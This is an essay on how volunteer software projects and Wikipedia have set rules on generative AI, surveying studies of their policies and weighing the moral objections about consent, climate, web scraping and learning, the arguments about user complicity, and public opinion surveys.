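# Moral disagreement about generative AI and the legitimacy of a community's ethical stance

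## How shared projects came to set rules on generative AI

A shared project is a voluntary group whose members make or maintain something together under common rules, such as a free software system or an online encyclopaedia. Since about 2024, many of these groups have had to decide what members may do with generative AI, which produces text, code, images or sound on request. The decision is hard partly because members disagree about whether using the tools is wrong, as well as about how well they work. Some object to any use and others see nothing to object to, but they all have to work under the same rules.

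*rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) describes this disagreement within the project that maintains the Rust programming language. Many Rust members find AI valuable, many others consider its effects on society and the climate so severe that no use is acceptable, and some are undecided. Nelson drafted the policy on the premise that these people will probably never agree, and five Rust teams adopted it in August 2026.

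Most of the rules concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of generative AI that produces text and code. Developers train an LLM on an enormous amount of existing writing and software, from which it learns statistical patterns. It then generates an answer piece by piece, each likely to follow what came before. Much of the training material is other people's copyrighted work, and training takes a great deal of electricity and hardware, so people can object to how LLMs are made whatever they think of the output. Newer products called coding agents use an LLM to read a project, write a change, test it and submit it with little human direction.

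### How a contribution gets in

Free software is software that anyone may inspect, change and redistribute under the terms of its licence. As Robles and German (2026) explain in *You can contribute if you*, people outside the core group can usually propose changes, called pull requests, through a public repository, which stores the code and its history online. Maintainers, the people responsible for the project, read each pull request, ask for revisions, and accept or refuse it. Many maintainers are volunteers.

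Robles and German model this review as an investment under uncertainty. Before LLMs, even a plausible change took effort to write, and from that effort a maintainer could infer that the change was probably worth reading. If a newcomer's change was weak, the effort still suggested someone worth teaching. An LLM can now produce the change, the covering explanation and the answers to a reviewer's questions at very little cost, while reading them takes as long as before. Rust's main repository had 1,281 open pull requests when Nelson wrote, and people willing to write code had long outnumbered people willing to review it. At Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, a member of the technical steering committee submitted a 19,000-line change generated with the coding agent Claude Code. More than 80 developers then petitioned for a ban on AI-assisted contributions, as Yang, He and Zhou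 (2026) recount in *To Ban or not to Ban?*

A maintainer can resent this burden, think generative AI is immoral, or do both. Written policies often mix the two complaints, so it is hard to tell how much of a given ban is a moral judgement.

### Stance, rule and legitimacy

A community can respond to the disagreement by taking a stance, setting a rule, or both. A stance is a position attributed to the community as a whole, whether or not it obliges members to do anything. A rule is a requirement with some consequence for breaking it. In July 2026 the members of Codeberg, a German association that hosts free software, adopted both in separate motions, which the association explained in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (FLOSS is short for free/libre and open source software). One motion took a stance by including the statement that LLMs are incompatible with responsibly creating and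 maintaining free software. The other set a rule by changing the terms of use to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, meaning roughly those that an LLM has written at a person's prompting. Projects that break this rule may be removed from Codeberg.

Legitimacy is a community's right to make a decision that members should accept even when they think it is mistaken. Suppose a contributor to Gentoo, a volunteer-built operating system based on Linux, thinks its ban on AI-made contributions is foolish. If Gentoo's council had the right to settle the matter, she should write her contributions without AI, though she can keep arguing for the ban's repeal.

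A rule about AI depends on that kind of acceptance more than most rules do, because maintainers can seldom check whether contributors followed it. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) write in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* that generated code is virtually impossible to distinguish from code a person wrote. Nelson concedes that parts of the Rust policy are unenforceable. The developers who proposed a ban at Debian, another Linux-based system, wrote in the ballot text of the *General Resolution* (2026) that they trusted the community to follow the ban in good faith.

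### From Gentoo's ban to the decisions of 2026

Written rules were rare at first. Xiao and colleagues searched 14,785 GitHub repositories sampled in February 2024 and found 13 documents with policies or guidance on generative AI. They searched for the names ChatGPT and Copilot, so they would have missed a policy that mentioned neither.

Gentoo acted early. Michał Górny, one of its developers, proposed on a mailing list that the project ban AI-generated code, documentation, messages and bug reports. Górny argued that the copyright status of the output was unclear, and that the tools produced plausible nonsense that not every contributor would know to watch for. Another objection was that the companies behind the tools wasted energy, gave employers an excuse for layoffs and helped spammers and fraudsters. Górny also thought it would be good to be able to say that Gentoo was "made by real people".

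The council voted on 14 April 2024, with six members in favour, none against and one absent (Gentoo, 2024). The motion forbids any content "created with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools". It also allows the council to revisit the matter if someone makes the case for a tool that poses no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. Read literally, this means that a tool that produced flawless code with no copyright problems would still have to pass an ethical test. However, several council members said they did not intend the policy to be permanent, at least in its current form. The ban covers only Gentoo's own work because, Górny admitted, the project could do little about AI use by the outside developers whose programs it distributes.

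Most other projects took up the question much later. In the sample of prominent projects that Yang and colleagues studied, the median date for adopting a policy was November 2025. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) tracked 92 files devoted solely to AI policy and found that 84 dated from 2026. The spread of coding agents probably explains much of the rush. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that close to 30% of projects on GitHub, and 76% of new ones, had adopted them by early 2026.

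Projects also borrowed from each other. Rouault (2026), who called a vote on a policy for the mapping program QGIS in *Call for vote on QEP 408*, had first suggested following LLVM, a set of compiler tools, because AI-written pull requests were starting to arrive. The database tool PostgREST has a ban that repeats Gentoo's almost word for word, judging by the extract in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026). The proposers of a ban at Debian listed the Gentoo and Codeberg policies among their sources. Debian's developers rejected that ban in August 2026, as Help Net Security reported in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. A proposal soon followed at F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, to adopt Debian's winning text with small changes as an *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI* while the project works out its own.

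### Four responses

The strictest response is a ban. The Zig programming language project accepts no LLM output, "whether it be code or prose". Yang and colleagues found that projects with bans think AI-generated work carries a risk that even careful review cannot manage. The maintainers of QEMU, a program for running virtual machines, decline such work because they consider its copyright and licence status ill-defined. A ban lets them settle the question before anyone spends time on a patch, but it also reduces the number of people who can take part.

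Far more projects permit AI with conditions. Contributors must typically understand the change, test it and take responsibility for it, and they must often disclose that they used an AI tool. Under Rust's strict policy, people may use LLMs to answer questions, analyse or check, but LLM-written code is acceptable only when it is non-critical, well tested, disclosed and arranged in advance. No reviewer has to look at such code. Nelson stresses that the policy is "not an official stance on LLMs".

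Neutrality means holding AI-assisted work to the same standards as any other work and passing no judgement on the tool. The text that won at Debian "neither endorses nor prohibits" generative AI, and it encourages disclosure without requiring it. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a set of extensions for the command line, put it more briefly: "Not a moral stance. Not a ban." Neutrality can be incomplete, however. The Debian text also describes the tools as capable of substantially improving contributors' productivity, and a member who thinks using them is wrong may well read that as an endorsement.

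A community can also state disapproval without imposing a ban. One of the losing Debian options would have encouraged contributors to avoid generative AI "where practical" while leaving them responsible for their own choice. A harsher one asked everyone, inside Debian and out, to refrain from using LLMs, and described a complete ban as "currently impractical". But it would have required members to write their messages to one another without AI help and to disclose any other use. The maintainers of Mastodon, a social network, take a milder position, saying they "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions.

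Policies often fit more than one of these categories. Yang and colleagues sorted 67 projects by their main approach but still found mixed reasoning in 23 of them. Many projects welcome AI-written code but not AI-written conversation. Hora and colleagues counted 78 policies that forbid AI-written text in comments and discussion, twice as many as permit it. A few groups fit none of the categories. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes projects whose maintainers use AI extensively but refuse all code from outsiders, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

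### What the policy studies found

Hora and colleagues made the largest of these counts. They took the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that met a minimum level of activity (stars are users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and searched three kinds of file for rules on AI. They found 245 repositories with a policy and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281. The three researchers then classified every policy by hand. Two of them independently classified a sample of 30 and agreed on 90% of the labels.

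Of the 281 policies, 214 permit AI for code and 20 encourage it, for a combined 83.3%. Another 42 (14.9%) forbid it, and the remaining five do not address code. Most projects have no policy at all, since only 245 of 2,000 (about 12%) have one. Permission also usually comes with conditions, as 67.3% of the policies require a high level of human involvement and 48.8% require disclosure.

Other studies drew their samples differently and arrived at somewhat different proportions.

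| Study | Source of the sample | Size | Restrictive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes | 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories | 118 policies | 22% discourage AI |
| Hora and colleagues | 2,000 most-starred repositories, plus 36 additions | 281 policies | 14.9% forbid AI in code |
| Yang and colleagues | 800 most-starred repositories, then links followed from them | 67 projects | 21% mainly prohibitionist |
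| Robles and German | The 118 policies of Hora and Robbes, plus a curated public list | 209 projects | 20% prohibit AI |

Hora and colleagues' first count was 78% permissive and their second was 83.3%, which they take as a sign that projects are not moving towards restriction. This is weak evidence of a trend because the two studies used different samples and categories. The first grouped outright bans with mild discouragement such as Mastodon's, while the second counted only prohibitions on code.

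Robles and German looked instead at the reasons projects give. They had Claude Code make a first pass through the policies, then checked every case by hand. Of their 209 projects, 42 prohibit AI (the match with the 42 in the larger study is a coincidence). Of these, 18 object mainly on grounds of code quality, 16 on legal uncertainty over copyright, and 8 on ethical principle. Many projects gave more than one reason, however. When Robles and German counted every reason mentioned, 34 projects cited the burden on maintainers, 33 cited quality, and 24 cited copyright or licensing.

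The total for ethics was also 8 in that count. But the category covers only exploited labour, the use of creators' work without consent, and environmental damage. Under a separate category, 15 projects objected that AI undermines trust and the human side of collaboration. Many people would also call that a moral complaint, so 8 is best treated as a minimum. Robles and German expect the reasons for a ban to matter later, because better tools or clearer law could lead some projects to lift theirs, while projects that object on ethical or community grounds have less reason to change their position.

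None of these figures represents free software as a whole, and Robles and German warn against using theirs that way. Samples of popular GitHub repositories leave out small projects and, unless someone adds them by hand, projects hosted elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that a few of the latter had moved in response to AI. A search of standard files also misses decisions announced in a blog post and rules that haven't been published, such as the notes Rust's moderators worked from until August 2026. Each policy also counts once however many members opposed it, so the data don't distinguish an evenly divided project from a unanimous one.

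The studies also cover only software, but volunteers elsewhere have faced the same choice. German-language Wikipedia banned LLM-generated articles in February 2026, with almost two-thirds of voters in favor, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. English-language editors followed in March. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly backed a rule against LLM-generated content in new or existing articles. Editors may still use an LLM's suggestions to polish their own prose. The guideline's stated reason, quoted in Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*, is that LLM text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies", among them the requirement for verifiable sources and the ban on original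 research. An editor could accept that reason without having a view on whether generative AI is wrong.

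## What ethical objections to generative AI claim

People who think generative AI is wrong often have several reasons. Ian Jackson wrote option 3 on Debian's 2026 ballot, a proposal to ask everyone to refrain from using LLMs. Jackson's list of problems included environmental damage, exploitation of authors, overloaded websites, hazards to users' mental health, fraud, and "ownership by horrible people and companies". A list like this is hard to accept or reject as a whole because each item depends on its own evidence and its own idea of what is wrong.

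Each objection can be split into four parts: a factual claim about what happens, a moral principle that makes it wrong, a judgement that the wrong outweighs whatever good the tools do, and a link from the companies' conduct to the person or project using their tools. Someone who rejects any one of these can reject the conclusion, so people who oppose a ban may have little else in common.

| Objection | Factual claim | Moral principle | Weighting | Link to the user |
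|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training without consent | Companies trained models on people's work without asking or paying | People should have a say in how others use what they make | Useful output doesn't make up for the taking | The tool works only because of the taking |
| Climate | AI data centres add to greenhouse gas emissions | Don't add to serious harm to others | Faster programming matters less than warming | Each use draws power and adds to demand |
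| Scraping | Companies' crawlers overload websites | Don't damage a shared resource or push your costs onto others | Time saved by users doesn't justify time lost by administrators | Use rewards the companies that run the crawlers |
| Learning and community | People who rely on LLMs learn less and burden reviewers | Members owe each other effort and teaching | More code isn't worth fewer capable maintainers | The user does the harm directly |

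### Training without consent

Few people dispute the basic facts about training. Hidde (2025) recounts in *Is "ethical AI" an oxymoron?* that Meta trained Llama 3 on Library Genesis, which includes millions of pirated papers and novels. OpenAI told a committee of the UK House of Lords that it could not train its models without copyrighted material.

The disagreement is about whether training on artists' work wronged anyone. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) argues that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft, and that many other AI applications probably do too. Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why artists may study and imitate each other but a company may not do the same with a machine. A principle that forbids the company from doing this might also forbid art students from learning that way. Models also generally encode statistical patterns from their training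 data, not copies of it.

James McIntyre tries to solve this problem by comparing a website to a gallery, whose owner may forbid photography while letting people look. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, objects that this protects the website's owner, who often isn't the artist. An illustrator who depends on Instagram for an audience has no bargaining power with Meta, which trains its own models on public Instagram posts. Bozenhard suggests a different distinction. People are answerable for how they draw on others' work, so we can blame a plagiarist or praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer, but a model is not answerable for anything. This is a real difference between human and machine learning, but Bozenhard admits that it is not yet clear what property right would follow from it. The developers who choose the training data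 are also people, so they can be asked to give reasons for their choices.

In free software the complaint is narrower, since the licences already permit reuse, usually on conditions such as keeping the author's name or releasing changes under the same licence. The objection is that companies ignored these conditions. *Against Vibes Part 2* (Bowman, 2026) doesn't accept this as a reason to avoid the tools. Bowman, an academic otherwise very hostile to the AI industry, thinks copyright itself does significant harm and asks who suffers when a model reproduces free code. An author who chose a licence to keep software free could reply that her terms matter even if she loses no money.

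### Scraping, learning and community

Crawlers are programs that collect web pages automatically, and by convention they skip any pages that a site's owner excludes in a file called robots.txt. Matthias Geiger, who wrote the ban proposed as Debian's option 1, complained that AI companies disregard this convention. He said their crawlers made parts of Debian's infrastructure unreachable and forced the project to put checks in front of its websites. Hidde collected similar reports. Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, saw a 50% increase in traffic from crawlers fetching its images, and Drew DeVault of the code-hosting service SourceHut spends 20% to 100% of his time in a given week fending crawlers off.

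Unlike the climate objection, the objection to crawlers comes from the people harmed. Hardly anyone defends the crawlers' behaviour, so the dispute is mostly about how it relates to contributors' use of LLMs. Refusing a patch written with an LLM does not keep crawlers away from Debian's servers, at least not directly.

The objection about learning doesn't depend on how the companies behave, so it would also apply to a model that ran on solar power and had every author's consent. Rust contributors described it at length in comments collected by nikomatsakis in *Diverse perspectives on AI from Rust contributors and maintainers*, a February 2026 summary. Nicholas Nethercote wrote that an LLM that fixes an easy bug takes a learning opportunity away from a person. Ralf Jung thought LLMs could be great tools for experts, but that people who use them too much too early may never become experts.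 Geiger applied the same point to succession in Debian, arguing that newcomers who depend on LLMs don't learn how the project works, so they can't replace a developer who burns out.

### The climate objection in numbers

Holger Levsen's option 8 at Debian was a position statement about climate. Levsen wrote that global LLM use accelerates the destruction of the planet's ecosystem, and could not understand how anyone could agree and not see it as a deal-breaker.

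In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity in the company's own data centres. This covers the AI chips, the computers that house them, idle machines kept in reserve, and overheads such as cooling, but not training the model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of development energy.

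A contributor who sends 20 median Gemini prompts a day would use about 1.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. An average American home uses that much in an hour and a half, according to Epoch AI's figure.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kWh each) of electricity in 2025. It projects 950 TWh for 2030, or around 3% of global electricity demand. Chat can account for only a small part of the 2025 total, since every person on Earth would have to send about 670 median Gemini prompts a day to use 485 TWh in a year. The rest goes to training, computing unrelated to AI, and much heavier uses of AI such as video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks, which the IEA estimates can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text generation.

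Coding agents are among these heavier uses, and many free software contributors now use them. Couch pointed out in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) that most discussion of the environmental impact of LLMs has been about the median query. Climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own Claude Code logs in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026). His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model works with). His best estimate is that this used 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt. The token counts are exact, but the energy figure could be anywhere from 70 to 330 kWh because Anthropic doesn't publish how much electricity a token uses.

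This is not an extreme case. *WFDB-x* (2026) reports that building a software package in seven programming languages with Claude took 4.73 billion input tokens in 15 days. Even if the model had read all of them from its cache, which uses the least energy, Couch's estimate of 39 Wh per million cached tokens gives about 184 kWh.

Suppose, then, that all 1,045 Debian developers used agents as heavily as Hausfather did, all year round.

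| Use | Calculation | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor, 20 chat prompts a day | 20 × 0.24 Wh × 365 | 1.75 kWh |
| One heavy user of coding agents | Hausfather's eight weeks, scaled to a year | about 1,100 kWh |
| All Debian developers as heavy users | 1,045 × 1,100 kWh | about 1.15 million kWh |
| All data centres in 2025 | IEA figure | 485 billion kWh |

Debian's share would be about 1/420,000. Hausfather estimates that a heavy user causes emissions of 370 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. At that rate, Debian's developers would cause about 390 tonnes a year, roughly as much as 84 American petrol cars.

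Figures for a single user help show what would change if that person stopped, while industry-wide figures help show whether governments, grid operators and companies should act on the growth of data centres. Neither answer follows from the other. A tiny personal share doesn't show that the total is harmless, because any large total consists of small shares. The total of 485 TWh also doesn't measure the effect of a developer asking an LLM to explain an error message. How serious the total is remains open to argument, because the IEA expects data centres to cause only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035, even after those emissions double to around 350 million tonnes.

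Some defenders of AI reply that it also helps the climate, for example through better rain forecasts and battery recycling. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) examined the most prominent of these claims and found that most concern older kinds of AI with a much lower environmental impact. Such claims do little to justify using an LLM to package software.

### From the companies' conduct to the user

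Geiger conceded in option 1 that individual LLM sessions "do not directly use massive resources". The objection to using the tools was that they can be used at all only because of the companies' unethical behaviour. Vernon (2026), in *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, an email to other Debian developers, accused the companies of "trying their best to make us all complicit". Neither Geiger nor Vernon set the argument out in full, but it seems to go something like this:

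1. The companies that make LLMs wrong other people, by taking their work, overloading their websites and adding to climate change.
2. The tools exist in their present form because of these wrongs.
3. Someone who uses the tools contributes to the wrongs, benefits from them or endorses them.
4. Anyone who contributes to a wrong, benefits from it or endorses it shares responsibility for it.
5. People should not share responsibility for a serious wrong without a strong enough reason.
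6. Work on a volunteer project is not a strong enough reason.
7. So members should not use the tools for the project's work.

A person can agree that the companies act wrongly and still doubt that using their products is wrong. The doubt is about the inference from the companies' wrongdoing to the user's, and it depends on what the user is alleged to have done.

**Contributing.** Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. Gardner, in *Complicity and causality*, also denies that anyone can be complicit without contributing causally. But a person can contribute to an outcome without making a difference to it. If ten people push a car that eight could have moved, all ten help to move it. Katz argues that a customer likewise contributes to a company's wrong even when so many others buy that the wrong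 would have happened anyway.

Bowman denies that users contribute at all, arguing that investors and lenders sustain the AI industry and that even a worldwide boycott would leave it as powerful as before. I'm not aware of any evidence for so strong a claim, and the IEA's findings are evidence against it.

 

The pace of data-centre building depends partly on the returns investors expect. The major model providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in a year, and investors presumably notice such figures. A subscription therefore probably contributes a little to the next round of training and building, although it cannot have contributed to the training of a model that already exists.

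Some philosophers think a person can be responsible for a result without causally contributing to it. Christopher Kutz holds people responsible for what they take part in, even if their part doesn't change the result, as with one airman among thousands in a bombing raid. But the airmen share a plan, and Katz finds it difficult to see a purchase as taking part in a group action. A developer who asks Claude about a bug has no common plan with anyone at Anthropic.

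**Benefiting.** Geiger's point that the tools exist because of unethical behaviour fits better here. A user gains from the taking of other people's work even if she never pays for the tool. But people often gain from past wrongs, and it isn't obvious that they must give up the gain. They may instead owe something to the victims, such as support for a law that would make companies pay authors. A programmer who stops using LLMs gives those authors nothing. The case for abstaining is stronger if benefiting encourages companies to take more work in the same way, but then the worry is about contributing to future wrongs.

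A Rust contributor called Cyborus04 wrote that a "live and let live" policy treats AI as morally neutral and so endorses it. Using a chatbot privately doesn't signal approval to anyone, but a project's public decision to welcome AI might. However, a project can permit something while saying that it disapproves. Levsen's option 8, for example, condemned LLM use but not the users, and left contributors free to decide. Fear of endorsing the industry is therefore a good reason to take a stance, but a much weaker reason to ban AI.

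### Replies to the complicity argument

The most common reply is that one user makes no difference. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) applies this reply to universities and argues that they have no strong moral reason to ban the tools. Companies build general-purpose models for everyone and would continue to do so whatever a single university decided. De Fine Licht considers a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which many torturers each add an imperceptible amount to a victim's pain. Together they plainly do wrong, which suggests that tiny contributions can matter. Another challenge is John Broome's principle of expected harm, which counts an act as morally significant if it raises the probability of harm. De Fine Licht answers that a single university's effect on the climate is practically zero.

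This reasoning is too hasty for a project like Debian. The emissions of 84 cars are small but not zero. De Fine Licht accepts that a renowned university such as MIT might influence what others do, and Debian is well known in its own field, as the F-Droid proposal shows. Debian's influence on others may well matter more than the electricity it uses.

Another reply is that other tools have tainted origins too. De Fine Licht points out that computers and servers contain materials whose extraction involves environmental damage and exploited labour. A university that banned everything of this kind could hardly function. Levsen found a version of this reply baffling, because if others are harming the climate, that is all the more reason to compensate for them. The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a tainted origin is always enough to rule a tool out. It is less effective against someone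 who thinks necessity can excuse using a tainted tool, since Debian needs computers to make an operating system but made one for about three decades without LLMs.

A contributor can also run a model on her own computer. Companies such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have published models that anyone can download, and Ralf Jung suggested that Rust could use one for code review, which would avoid some of his concerns about dependence on vendors. A person who runs a model locally pays no subscription to an AI company and sends it no private data. De Fine Licht adds that tools built on such models are further removed from the original wrongdoing, which on some theories reduces the user's complicity. But the model was still very likely trained on work taken without consent, so local models could satisfy a person who objects to contributing to that wrongdoing but not one who objects to benefiting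 from it.

Local models don't necessarily save electricity either. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports 98.6 to 3,590 joules per prompt on consumer hardware, or about 0.03 to 1 Wh. The highest figure is for a small model that generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. That figure is about four times Google's median, even though it covers only the graphics processor.

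Someone may eventually build a model that avoids all the ethical objections. In *Programming and GR 2026 002*, a Debian voter considered today's LLMs "highly problematic" but saw no technical reason why they must stay that way. Cyborus04 doubted that anyone could train a comparable model on licensed data alone.

### The moral case for use

Supporters of AI use also make moral arguments, which have the same four parts. One argument is about accessibility. Hidde avoids generative AI by default, but hears from disabled friends and colleagues that AI tools remove barriers, and thinks this kind of benefit can outweigh the ethical problems. A ban with no exceptions could exclude some people from a project. But disabled people don't all have the same interests, and someone who needs a tool might also object to how a company made it. The queer and disabled fiction writers in *Precarity and Solidarity*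 (2024) were unanimous that companies should not train on copyrighted creative work without consent and compensation.

Another argument, made in option 5, the text that won at Debian, is that AI tools let volunteers spend more of their limited time on work that needs expertise and judgement. Pete LeVasseur gave an example from Rust, where contributors maintained the glossary of a language specification separately from its chapters, so the definitions drifted apart. An agent gradually moved the glossary entries into the chapters, which LeVasseur thought was drudgery that people would never have got round to. If AI helps volunteers fix more bugs, a ban also harms the users who have to wait longer for fixes. This argument assumes that AI reduces the total amount of work. Gard Spreemann, who proposed keeping AI output out of Debian in option 7, argued that the extra care such output requires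 often falls on people other than those using the AI.

nikomatsakis, who co-leads Rust's language design team, hopes that AI will bring in people whom the language barrier or the complexity of the code has kept out. He describes his own experience of the tools as feeling "empowered". This is almost the reverse of Jung's worry about beginners, and both could be right about different people. There may also be other ways to help. Jieyou Xu, a Rust contributor who triages bug reports, would rather people wrote in their native language, because maintainers can then check a translation against the original.

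Finally, some contributors appeal to the freedom to choose one's own tools. The Rust contributor davidtwco thought that using AI was a personal decision on which reasonable people will differ, and that the project should be a "big tent". Debian has a similar tradition, and even Spreemann's proposal allowed contributors to use AI for research and analysis, on the grounds that the project doesn't typically dictate their tools. This argument is most persuasive when the choice affects nobody else, and less so when a reviewer has to spend an evening reading the result. Reviewers have a similar claim to decide what they work on.

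### Which disputes evidence could settle

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. If AI companies published their energy use per token, Hausfather would not need to give a range of 70 to 330 kWh. Researchers could follow newcomers for several years to see whether those who rely on LLMs become competent maintainers. Projects could record whether AI-assisted patches save more hours than reviewers lose on them. Somebody could try to train a competitive model on licensed data, which would show whether Cyborus04 is right.

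Changes in the technology could also remove some objections. Levsen wrote that LLM technology itself was not the concern, so clean electricity would presumably resolve much of the objection in option 8. Hausfather calculates that his footprint would fall by roughly 90% on largely clean power, although many new American data centres are planned to generate their own electricity, mostly from gas. Bowman considers the resource argument's dependence on model efficiency a weakness. But people were right to object to leaded petrol, even though they had no reason to continue once refiners removed the lead.

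Evidence cannot settle other disputes, such as whether a company wrongs an author by training on her work if she loses nothing by it, or whether people share responsibility for harm that would have happened without them. Nor can it determine how much a volunteer's free evening should count against damage to people who will never use the software. Bowman rejects weighing harms against benefits in this way, while de Fine Licht relies on it throughout.

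Levsen and Hausfather both regard climate change as an emergency or something close to it. Hausfather calculated that a year of his AI use causes about half the emissions of a return flight between San Francisco and New York, and concluded that guilt and abstinence were not the right response. Levsen considers LLMs' contribution to climate change reason enough to reject them. More precise figures would probably not change either man's mind.

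## How people's views on AI ethics differ and how firmly they hold them

Levsen and Hausfather worry about the same problem but disagree about LLMs. Surveys give some idea of how common such disagreements are, although most measure how people feel about AI rather than whether they think using it is wrong.

### Public opinion in 2025 and 2026

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, only 37% had been mainly concerned and 18% mainly excited. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular, when the concerned share rose from 38% to 52%. That share has hardly changed since, although Pew Research Center describes concern as growing over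 time.

A person can worry about losing her job to AI without thinking that anyone has done wrong. In Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral*, a survey of 1,000 American adults from early 2025, respondents rated AI itself on a scale from 1 (extremely immoral) to 7 (extremely moral). The midpoint was the most common answer, at 39%. Another 36% rated AI on the immoral side and 25% on the moral side, but only about one in eight respondents chose 1 or 7.

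Opinion also varies widely by region. Ipsos (2026) asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI make them excited, and whether they make them nervous.

| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

People could agree with both statements, and in the Asia-Pacific region at least 16% must have. In Britain 62% were nervous, well above the European figure, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Worldwide, 49% agreed that AI's potential benefits for society outweigh its environmental costs. The public is therefore far from agreement on the issue Levsen's objection concerns, although the other 51% presumably includes people with no opinion.

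Attitudes toward AI depend on what it is used for as well as where people live. GMA Network reported that YouGov surveyed nearly 10,000 people in six countries and territories about AI romance and intimacy, and found what YouGov called "a profound ideological split between Western and Asian markets". Contributors to a project that spans several continents may have some of the same differences.

Young people are not reliably more enthusiastic about AI than older people. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* shows that US adults under 30 have become more worried about AI and less excited by it. The evidence on gender is thinner. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether developers should build systems such as an AI lawyer or a nutrition planner. Participants who were not men were about 15 percentage points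 less likely to say yes, after adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics.

People who use AI more tend to accept it more. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.22 between Americans' experience with AI and their acceptance of it, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in acceptance. Using AI might make people more comfortable with it, or people who object to it might avoid it. Avoidance can't fully explain the correlation, because experience also went with acceptance of uses that an employer or a public body had chosen. Mun and colleagues found that frequent users of generative AI were more accepting, but that people who understood AI ethics better were less so.

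None of these surveys sampled free software contributors. Contributors are far more likely than the average person to know how an LLM works, or to have written code that a company used to train one, so a project can't infer its members' views from national polls.

### Opposition on moral grounds

Psychologists say that people moralize something when they come to see it as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference or convenience. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) ran four sets of studies to find out how far people have moralized AI.

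A study of moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 found that AI was moralized at levels comparable to vaccines and genetically modified food, two technologies with well-known moral opponents. Moralization of AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. These findings are evidence about public debate more than private conviction, since a journalist can report a moral dispute without taking a side.

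The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications, including AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the application. Most opponents gave answers with three features that the researchers treat as signs of a moral motive. They would still object if the application proved safe and beneficial (consequence insensitivity), they considered a small amount of it as wrong as a large amount (quantity insensitivity), and they thought it wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs (universalism).

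"Most opponents" of an AI application can be a small part of the public. If just over half of opponents were consequence-insensitive, meaning that they disregarded risks and benefits, they would make up about 3% of Americans for the least opposed application and 22% for the most opposed. In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents were consequence-insensitive about art, companionship and legal AI, but not about the fourth application, presumably chatbots. Chatbots are the closest of the four to the tools that free software contributors use.

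People who opposed one application also tended to oppose the others. The researchers used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that tests whether unobserved variables could explain why answers go together. A single variable, a general tendency to moralize AI, fitted the answers best. Yet people usually gave practical reasons for their opposition. In a summary reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, one of the researchers concluded from this that a person who offers one failed objection after another is probably expressing a feeling rather than reasoning.

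A single underlying variable is weak evidence for this, though it may be true of some opponents. Several objections apply to almost every kind of generative AI. Someone who thinks companies had no right to train on people's work without asking has the same reason to oppose AI art, chatbots and legal tools, so her answers would correlate as closely as those of someone who simply dislikes AI. Holding several objections and falling back on another when one fails doesn't show bad faith either. Jackson's list at Debian contained at least six objections, and Jackson could give up the one about mental health and consistently keep the rest.

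In the last study, the researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 and 573 days for a task in which using AI would help them. Participants whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average person and someone more opposed than five-sixths of the sample) used AI 42% less. People therefore acted on their views long after stating them, even when it meant giving up useful help.

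### Whether nothing would change an opponent's mind

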